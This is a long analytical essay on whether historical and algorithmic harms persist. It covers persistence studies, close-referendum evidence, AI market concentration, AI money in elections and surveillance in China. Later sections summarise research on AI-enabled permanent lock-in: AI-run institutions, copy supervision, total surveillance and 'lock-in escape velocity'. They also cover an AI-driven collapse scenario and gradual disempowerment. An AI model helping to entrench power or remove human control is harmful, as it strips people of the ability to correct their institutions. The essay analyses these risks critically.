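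Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 published studies. After they allowed for simple regional trends, 11 of the results were no longer statistically significant. They next allowed for location more flexibly and divided the places into a few large groups, usually four, so that near neighbours would rarely count as separate evidence. Only two of the 30 results were then significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one part of the map.

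*Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) found that simple checks for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half. Studies with apparently credible designs did no better than simple correlations, so a clever design alone is not enough to guard against inflated estimates.

The conclusions are less damning for individual studies than the totals suggest. Conley and Kelly name work by Dell, Nunn, and Acemoglu and colleagues among the notable examples of the literature, but say they aren't trying to disprove any single paper. A study whose main result fails their test may contain other results that would pass, and a result that isn't significant may still be true. With only four groups of places, an estimate has to be more than three times its standard error to pass, so the test will miss many real effects of moderate size. They conclude that the legacies of history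 may be overwhelming or trivial, and that the existing data aren't enough to tell which.

Defenders of the three studies can cite other evidence. Dell compared places close to one boundary and allowed for smooth trends in latitude and longitude, which makes a broad regional pattern a less likely explanation, although one boundary in one region still provides few independent comparisons. Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans who live further from the coast, and so further from the slave ships, are more trusting, but they found no such pattern in places outside Africa that had no comparable slave trade. If distance from the coast affected trust for some ordinary geographical reason, the pattern should have appeared in both.

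David Albouy argued in 2012 that Acemoglu and colleagues had used many unreliable death rates, because they had assigned figures from one country to another or mixed soldiers on campaign with soldiers in barracks. They replied that year that he had discarded almost 60% of the sample, including all of Latin America. They also showed that the results became stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint about data, but it doesn't address the objection that settlers brought other things besides institutions, such as schooling and skills. It also doesn't show that 64 countries on a few continents amount to 64 independent observations.

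The literature shouldn't be dismissed, but researchers are usually more confident in its findings than they should be. Effects lasting two or more centuries are plausible, and Dell's study is probably the hardest of the three to explain away, but the size of the effects is much less certain. Selection is also a problem, as it is with scandals. Researchers look for old institutions whose traces seem visible today, and journals prefer striking results, so an unequal institution whose effects vanished within 50 years is unlikely to become the subject of a famous paper.

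This criticism applies less to the boundary studies of redlining. They compare two sides of the same street or railway line, so a regional trend affects both sides alike, and they repeat the comparison in cities across the country. They also follow the same places every decade, showing when the gap grew and shrank. A study with one historical variable and one modern outcome can't distinguish a gap that has been shrinking for centuries from one that appeared in the past 50 years.

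### What happens after a close vote

A better sample would include policies that faded as well as ones that lasted. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff assembled one for *Persistence in Policy*, a study of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums from 1900 onwards. He traced whether each policy was in force in later decades, whether or not it had passed.

The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Delis and colleagues applied the same method to bank loans. A policy that wins 50.3% of the vote is probably about as popular, on average, as one that wins 49.7%, and rain on polling day or a printing error could have reversed either result. If policies that narrowly passed are much more likely to exist a century later than those that narrowly failed, the vote itself must have caused the difference.

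Just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. States eventually adopted many of the policies that voters had rejected, so a narrow victory often only brought the same policy sooner. Of every ten policies that narrowly passed, about eight survived, but roughly four of those would have been in force anyway. The other four were in force only because of a handful of votes cast a century earlier. The lasting effect of a typical close vote is therefore about half as large as the survival rate alone would suggest.

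The remaining gap is still very large. It starts at 100 points at the vote, since one policy passes and the other doesn't. If it shrinks at a steady rate to 40 points after 100 years, about 80% of it carries over each generation, and it takes 76 years to halve. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and in referendums abroad, so the result doesn't seem to be limited to American state politics.

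Policies might last because public attention declines after the vote. Campaigners move on to other causes, politicians see little to gain from reopening the question, and a policy can stay in place for decades even though the electorate would no longer choose it. Freitas-Groff concludes that this explanation is simpler and fits the evidence better than the alternatives, which are that the law makes policies hard to repeal, that people who benefit defend them, or that voters grow to like them.

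How long a decision's effect lasts could depend strongly on political attention. In a simple model, an issue has some chance each year of returning to the political agenda, and when it does, the outcome depends only on current opinion. The effect of the original decision then lasts only until the issue returns.

| Chance each year that the issue returns | Effect left after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
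|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 91% | 63% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost none | None |

The model matches the result for close referendums only if an issue returns about once in 110 years. If people reopened an issue every five years, almost no trace of the original decision would remain after half a century. The effect of a decision lasts longer in real politics than in the model, because a policy can change opinions and create groups that defend it. But the model shows that a rule can last without powerful defenders.

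### Obscure rules and public scandals

By this reasoning, the most persistent algorithmic harms should be the ones that nobody argues about. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal lasted for years but ended once courts, journalists and politicians gave them sustained attention. A variable in a lender's model, or the definition of need in hospital software, gets no such attention unless an outsider happens to examine it. Redlining partly fits this pattern. In the 1970s, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act made lenders reveal more about their mortgages, and the effect of the redlining maps on house prices disappeared within about a decade. Other laws took effect at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much disclosure contributed.

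The comparison with referendums has limits. Every policy in Freitas-Groff's data got public attention at least once, when voters decided on it. Most rules inside software never do, which could make them last longer. But companies replace software much more often than states replace laws, and they could drop a bad rule each time. Whether they do probably depends on whether anyone remembers why the rule is there. If a new supplier copies the old criteria, or trains its model on the old decisions, the rule can survive several generations of software without anyone choosing it again.

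Close votes also concern individual policies, most of which have little to do with inequality. The study can't show how long an imbalance of power would last if the group that gained from it also controlled the agenda. Such a group could deliberately keep an issue away from voters, and public inattention would then result from its power, not just from people losing interest.

Public inattention also helps keep protective laws in place. A ban on discriminatory scoring that narrowly passes should be about 40 percentage points more likely to exist in a century than one that narrowly fails, and a narrowly rejected protection has a better than even chance of still being absent then. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the 1991 statute on disparate impact both remain in force, although federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. Freitas-Groff's data record whether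 a policy is in force, not whether officials apply it. Inattention can protect a law from repeal and still let its enforcement lapse without much protest.

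## Economic and political data on who gains power from AI

An unfair rule can survive because nobody pays attention to it or because a group that gains from it defends it. Some writers fear that AI is creating such a group. In their account, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend some of their wealth on political influence and use it to shape the rules on AI. This would complete the loop between wealth and power that Acemoglu and Robinson described.

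In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes in detail how AI companies could gain economic and political power. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. The companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a country or a competitor by cutting off software it depends on. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The first step depends on how well the leading companies are protected from cheaper competitors.

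### Jobs, pay and labour's share of income

The clearest sign that AI has reduced demand for workers is in the employment of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records for millions of Americans and finds that, after late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and pay hardly changed.

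*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect in Denmark. It linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. A survey of people with jobs would partly miss people employers never hired, which may explain some of the difference from the American results. The Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in 2025. AI has become much more capable since then, so the Danish result is weak evidence about the present.

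Earlier automation also had mixed effects, according to research on industrial robots reviewed in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). Robots reduced jobs and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany they displaced factory workers, but new service jobs made up for the losses. In Japan cheaper robots raised employment because companies produced more.

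Labour's share of income has fallen, but AI is only one possible reason. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline came before modern AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research that links the earlier decline to the growth of a few very profitable firms. If that is right, market concentration could reduce labour's share even where AI replaces no workers.

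Who receives AI's profits is a poor guide to who decides what AI companies do, because capital income also reaches many people with no control over the companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has about 61% of the votes, so a pension fund can profit from Meta but cannot outvote him. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation took about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint the board. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger but did not include that right.

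### Concentration from models to chips

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu compiled these figures as of July 2026.

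| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

One firm also supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run these models, which implies an index of at least 7,400.

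The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers want to be able to switch between models, so the figure probably understates concentration among ordinary users. It does show how far cheap Chinese models have spread. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity on the service, and American developers' models for 33%. American companies use Chinese models too. In October 2025, chief executive Brian Chesky said Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

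A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the maker raises prices or closes. This limits the power of any one model maker, but the company still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. Even when many firms compete, they may be concentrated in a few countries. Akimitsu grouped the most advanced models by their developers' nationality and found that the concentration index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them came from the United States or China.

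A high index doesn't prove that a firm can exploit its customers, since it may have won its share by being better. The greatest danger at the top of the supply chain is a refusal to supply. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost. If gallium were 0.1% of that cost, doubling its price would raise the total by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer can't make the chip without gallium, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. This kind of power belongs mainly to governments, which didn't need AI profits to acquire it.

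Hiring data show that the leading firms in a concentrated market can still change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recruiters received 56% of AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In the United States and Europe, firms that had already hired more AI workers attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new ones, a feedback that can let one firm dominate. Yet only 73% of the firms at the centre of the American AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the networks for other kinds of work. If those rates held and no firm returned, about a fifth of the AI leaders would remain after five years, compared with about three-fifths of the others. The data end in 2022, just as the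 current AI boom began.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two. A company spends far more to train a model than to answer each question, so its average cost falls as it gains customers. Those customers may also supply data that improve the next model.

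Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Followers also pay much less than leaders to reach the same level of ability. If that cost halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million, excluding research, to train a model well ahead of GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib also don't think user data will protect the leaders, because companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

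This is a good argument against permanent monopoly prices for models, but it is less reassuring about power, because a six-month lead could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a war. It also covers only models. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company could favour its own models over those of rivals that rent its computers.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045 in which world output is $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and earn $10 trillion each in revenue. Competition holds profits to 1%, or $100 billion per company, so together they keep only 0.06% of world output. With margins of 30%, they would keep 1.8%. But at 1% margins, the companies spend nearly $40 trillion a year, mostly on energy and computing, and Akimitsu's figures show that a few firms dominate the supply of advanced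 chips. Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains. They also describe the four low-profit companies as immensely powerful.

### The cost of leaving a provider

A company may have several AI providers to choose from and still be unable to leave the one it uses, because it has fitted its data, software and staff training to that provider's system. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how this affects harm. A vendor decides how much to spend on making its system safer, and the buyer decides how closely to monitor it. Evidence of harm helps the buyer only if it can demand compensation or credibly threaten to leave. Its effective recourse is therefore

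full recourse / (1 + switching cost)

A buyer keeps half its recourse when the switching cost is 1 but only a tenth when it is 9, so at the higher cost it monitors less. Regulators then receive less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm. The vendor still supplies whatever documents buyers require, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

In their example, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing.

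| Switching cost | Independent audits | Buyer's monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 1 | No | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The same equations give a 0.21 chance of harm even when switching is free, so easy exit alone doesn't solve the problem. Independent audits can solve it at any switching cost. Audits less than half as strong as those in the table would be enough here, provided auditors have real access and regulators act on what they find.

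The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one vendor. It may also be too optimistic about lending and hiring, because its buyer monitors to limit harm to itself, whereas refused applicants bear most of the loss from a faulty lending algorithm. Dependence causes harm in the model, but harm cannot increase dependence.

### Money in the 2026 American elections

Even very concentrated profits need not produce a lasting imbalance of power if voters can tax them. A model in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) implies that concentration can make AI's gains easier to share, because large profits can fund payments to the public. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think there is a good chance that the returns from automation will go to a few companies, but note that people can still vote to tax and regulate them. Both arguments assume that a wealthy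 industry can't stop the public from taxing it.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, was one way the AI industry sought to influence the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry's central demand is a single national framework in place of differing state laws (The Next Web, 2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could override protections like the Illinois ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment.

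The AI industry's political groups did badly in the 2026 midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs won in safe seats, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Most Republicans supported by AI groups lost, including the groups' biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the news outlet Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

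These results are better evidence that money can't guarantee victory than that it has no effect. Democrats won by a wide margin, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Gage also reports that pro-industry groups were outspent, with $27.9 million by 6 November against $44.4 million from groups favouring AI safety or populist limits on AI. Some of the opposing money also came from the AI industry. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) quotes White's view that the contest mirrored the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The election is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the whole industry wanted the same thing.

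Companies can also get the policies they want without winning elections. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws almost a year before the vote, although that doesn't show that donations caused the order. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state senate.

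Researchers disagree about how much the rich influence American policy in general. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once it controlled for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found in response that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of those questions, and that the rich got their way on only 53% of the rest. But both studies cover only questions that pollsters asked. Pollsters would rarely ask about an obscure rule on who may inspect a hiring model, and industry lobbyists probably face less opposition over such a rule than in a Senate race.

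### Facial recognition and protest in China

In China the state buys the technology directly, so political influence doesn't have to come through elections. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tests whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule strengthen each other. The economists combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition software, and more cameras to use with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

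To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used weather that makes protests more likely, since local governments can't control it. Such weather led to less unrest where governments had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The result held after accounting for other differences, such as local wealth. However, the study couldn't directly measure the effect of the purchases, and places that buy cameras may also adopt other methods of control. News reports of unrest also miss protests that censors hide.

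The sellers also gained. In the two years after winning a government contract, a company produced about 49% more software than before, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms suffered.

This is the best evidence of AI contributing to a structural power imbalance, because protest is one way people correct harm. Surveillance that suppresses protest raises *r* for every other grievance. But the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how much it changed who holds power. The Chinese government had contained protest for decades before it had facial recognition.

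### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 risks over the next five years. They estimated that power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

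Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They defined a catastrophe very broadly, including both a financial loss above $100 billion and "authoritarian lock-in". The experts gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5%, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 71% likely. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the experts may still have overestimated small probabilities. They rated each risk separately, so their answers don't show whether discrimination leads to centralised power.

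### Whether unfair decisions feed the concentration

Algorithmic harms lead to lasting imbalances of power only if they help someone gain or keep power, and most known cases don't. Robodebt and MiDAS relied on crude averaging that needed no advanced AI, and the money they wrongly took went to governments. Making every lender's and employer's model perfectly fair also wouldn't change the concentration in chip packaging, where one company packages about 90% of advanced AI chips.

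Unfair refusals are also an unlikely source of the industry's wealth. A lender that wrongly rejects creditworthy people usually loses profit, as the lending models showed, and a vendor that charges by subscription earns the same whether or not its software is fair. Unfairness is profitable when accurate predictions let a company avoid people whom past injustice has made expensive to serve. But the large AI companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, cloud computing and access to models, and no study has shown that discrimination explains their market position.

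In most cases, shared causes better explain why algorithmic harm and lasting power occur together. Marciniak argues that a private company comes closest to governing people when its service is important to their lives and hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. Those conditions let a company keep its customers and let a faulty model go uncorrected. For instance, if Mobley's allegations against Workday are true, employers' wide use of its software would explain both its power over applicants and the number of people its mistakes affect. Correcting the model would help applicants but would not reduce Workday's power.

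Unfair decisions can weaken their victims politically even when no AI company benefits. In *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?* (2019), the political scientist Ariel White used court records from Harris County, Texas, to measure how jail affects voting. The county assigns minor criminal cases at random to courtrooms, some of which jail more people than others. A short jail sentence made a person several percentage points less likely to vote in the next election, and the effect was concentrated among Black defendants. Software that led police to arrest more people from one group could therefore reduce that group's turnout. That would widen an imbalance between groups of citizens, which is separate from the growing power of AI's owners over everyone else.

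Surveillance is the clearest case in which harm and concentration of power reinforce each other, because the government is paying for control over people. Ordinary remedies for algorithmic unfairness could make this harm worse. For example, if a facial recognition system often failed to identify members of an ethnic minority, correcting the error would make their protests easier to suppress.

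## Arguments that advanced AI could make inequality permanent

Economists can still measure a gap in household consumption left by Peru's forced labour system, which ended about two centuries ago. That is a long time for a distributive harm to last, but indefinite lock-in would last about as long as civilisation. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make such lock-in possible by removing the forces that have always ended old social orders.

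### Why past regimes and fortunes did not last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss why governments have fallen. Foreign rivals defeat them, as the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Rulers die, and their successors want something different. New technology favours new groups and values, as when printing helped spread Protestantism. People inside the country also rebel, sometimes with soldiers and officials joining them or standing aside.

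Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most would lose power for other reasons.

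The fall of a government doesn't necessarily reduce inequality, since new rulers can take over old institutions, as local elites did in many former colonies. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, describe a separate, economic limit on inequality. When rich people save, they pay for more machines and buildings. As long as those need workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. On this account, inequality has often grown for other reasons, but the inequality that comes from accumulating capital has tended to correct itself.

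| Brake on inequality or power | How advanced AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI systems don't age, and could pursue a ruler's goals after the ruler dies |
| Rebellion | AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can bring down a government |
| Foreign rivals | One power could dominate the world, or rivals could let AI enforce a permanent treaty |
| New technology | A dominant power could control each invention, and major inventions may eventually run out |
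| Scarce labour | If machines do all the work, more capital no longer raises wages |

### How an AI-run institution could keep its goals

People have to guess what the framers of an old constitution would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that understands its goals in detail, and consult it whenever a hard case arises. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

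The institution must keep the stored mind from decaying, which digital copying makes fairly easy. If each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, an institution with one copy gets the digit wrong about once in 100 checks. With three copies, it can use the majority value, which is wrong only when at least two copies are corrupted, about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 checks. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one fire or earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

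But error correction doesn't stop an AI from changing its mind. An AI that runs a country has to learn new facts, and learning could alter its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to a tested state, and have copies that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. If some idea kept unsettling its AIs, it could keep them away from that idea, or even halt philosophical and technological progress.

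Enforcement would no longer depend on people's loyalty. AI systems could run the army, the police and the energy supply, so a strike or mutiny would achieve little. In the most extreme arrangement, one loyal AI would watch each person all the time. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year per person. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the annual cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution in power would mainly have to stop others from building powerful weapons, forming a rival power or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about whether a cyberattack could disable a world with such centralised power.

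The argument depends on three large assumptions. AGI must be able to do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Somebody must solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. And an institution must already have uncontested military and economic dominance and want to keep it. The alignment problem would be easier for such an institution than for today's companies, because it could ban competing systems and test its own for as long as it liked.

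Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and physical security solid, and are less certain about alignment and drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up progress to avoid change. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't later change, or that most people may reach similar values after enough reflection. A stable institution also wouldn't have to be oppressive, since it could prevent coups and still let people change the law by voting.

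### Lock-in escape velocity

A government might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It resembles the loop in which wealth brings power and power brings more wealth, except that here leaders use their power to stay in power longer.

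Longer terms alone are not enough. The table compares three ways leaders' rule might continue, assuming they have a 90% chance of surviving their first ten-year term.

| Time since they took power | Ten-year terms, 90% chance each | Doubling terms, 90% chance each | Doubling terms, with the risk of losing power halving each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 years | Almost none | 48% | 81% |
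| 1.3 million years | None | 17% | 81% |

Even if each term lasted twice as long as the one before, leaders who faced a constant 10% risk of losing power each term would eventually lose it. To stay in power indefinitely, they would need the risk to fall quickly towards zero, which AI-run institutions are supposed to make possible. Most of the danger to the leaders would then come at the beginning, while their methods were still crude, so opponents would have their best chance of stopping them then.

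Leaders could start entrenching their power without any plan for the distant future. If AI greatly speeds up research and war, rulers might live through upheavals that once took centuries, so they would want much more stability just to stay safe. MacAskill adds that longer lives would make power more valuable to those who hold it. Almost any goal, including keeping out someone worse, gives people some reason to keep power a little longer.

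### What could carry a present loss into the far future

Lock-in escape velocity starts with people who hold power, and refusing someone a loan doesn't help anyone secure power for the next 20 years. The process therefore can't directly make an ordinary distributive harm last into the far future. It could do so indirectly if the harm affects who has a say when the rules become permanent. For example, a group that loses its votes because of biased policing might have no influence on a constitution that AI then enforces for a million years. The group would remain excluded even if its original losses had ended long before.

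Advanced AI could also make inequality permanent more directly, through wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace labour, the economic check on inequality would disappear. People would no longer earn wages they could save, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition or to their heirs, especially those who saved the most and invested for the long run.

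A lender that wrongly refuses a family a loan could leave it with investments worth 100 while another family has 110. If both live entirely on their investments, save the same share of their income and earn the same return, the richer family will always have 10% more. In the terms used for other gaps, *r* is 1 for this relative difference. If the richer family instead earns 5% a year and the poorer one 4%, and both reinvest everything, the richer family will have about 2.9 times as much after a century.

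Returns may well differ in this way, because some of the fastest-growing companies accept only large investors. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. After full automation, the figure for income could settle around 0.95 even if returns were equal. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

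In such a world, a harm that leaves someone with nothing would matter far more than one that leaves them 10% poorer. A patient family that starts with 100 can overtake a careless one that starts with 110, but a family with neither savings nor wages has nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Even owning a modest house might not help much, because Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the value of houses far less than that of shares.

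The same logic applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up partly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If production no longer depends on workers, incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Gaps left by slavery and colonial rule could then stop closing.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global, progressive tax on capital could contain inequality. Whether these claims hold depends largely on how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ and who ultimately bears a tax. For instance, owners have to use income to replace equipment that wears out quickly, which leaves them less to reinvest. Even if every economic assumption holds, the gap lasts only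 while governments protect the property and choose not to redistribute it.

### Harms that accumulate until society collapses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how present harms could contribute to an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or leave humanity's prospects permanently and drastically worse. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms could weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. Most writers on AI risk instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

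The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it almost impossible to agree on basic facts. Hackers can break into homes through ordinary appliances, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched.

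Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI trading, crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society could have survived any one of the earlier harms, but together they left it unable to cope with the blackout.

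The hypothesis holds only if damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 10 units, and AI reduces that capacity by 2 units a year while courts, regulators and engineers restore 1.5. After ten years the capacity is down to 5, so a shock of 6, which the society could once have absorbed, causes a collapse. If repairs restored 2 units a year, the same harms could continue indefinitely without accumulating. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate and treats the timing as illustrative.

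Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide. Most of the disrupted economies recovered, however, so it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible.

A collapse also seems unlikely to make inequality permanent. Trammell and Patel note that large wars have been among the shocks that reset the growth of fortunes. A worldwide breakdown would hurt poor people badly and might create new hierarchies, but it would also destroy many of the courts, banks and security forces that maintain existing ones. The permanent harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a loss for humanity as a whole.

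### A stable order that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which society keeps working but people lose control of it. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas need people to spread them. Institutions have always depended on people, so this dependence is easy to overlook.

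AI could gradually remove people's influence over companies and governments. A firm that lets AI make decisions may outcompete one that insists on human managers, and a government may automate its army and administration for fear of falling behind its rivals. Society as a whole could drift away from what people want without any company or AI system planning a takeover, even if each system does exactly what its operator asks.

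People could lose leverage over their government if less of its revenue came from their work. Suppose their work provides 80% of that revenue. A general strike would cost the government most of its income, so it would have a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later provided 90% and people's work only 10%, the same strike would cost the government a tenth of its income. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

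Attempts to protect people can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, so institutions that usually restrain each other could fail together.

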